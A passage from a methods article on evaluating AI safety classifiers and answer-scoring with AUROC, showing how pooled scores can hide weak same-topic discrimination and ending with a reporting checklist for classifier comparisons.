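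The AUROC over all responses was 0.799, which hides the weaker result because 99% of the pairs joined responses to different questions. Among pairs of responses to the same question, the right answer scored higher only 58.3% of the time. (This differs from 0.615 because it gives more weight to questions with more pairs.)

Part of the advantage in ranking questions came from very easy and very hard ones. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions to which a model had given both right and wrong answers, the measure for questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference shrank to 0.051, and its interval (−0.007 to 0.112) included zero.

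Guards could have the same weakness. If most test texts about weapons are unsafe and most about cooking are harmless, a guard can get a high AUROC by recognising the topic alone. To test for this, one can collect pairs of unsafe and harmless requests on the same topic, such as how to poison a dog and how to treat a poisoned one, and count how often the unsafe request scores higher. Two guards with the same overall AUROC may perform very differently on such pairs.

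### A reporting checklist

- The exact model versions, number format and software, with each model's full prompt and policy.
- The label tokens, their position, the treatment of spelling variants, and whether the model reasons first.
- The source of the texts and labels, the number of unsafe and harmless texts in each group, and any texts left out.
- Which data set the temperatures, mappings and thresholds, and how related texts were kept out of the test set.
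- AUROC overall and within each group.
- Recall at the false-positive rate the service can accept, with the number of harmless texts behind it.
- Log loss or Brier score before and after calibration, and the share of unsafe texts in the test set.
- A paired 95% interval for every difference between models, with the unit of resampling.
- The range of mixes over which the winner stays the same.
- A file with each text's identifier, label, group and margin from both models.
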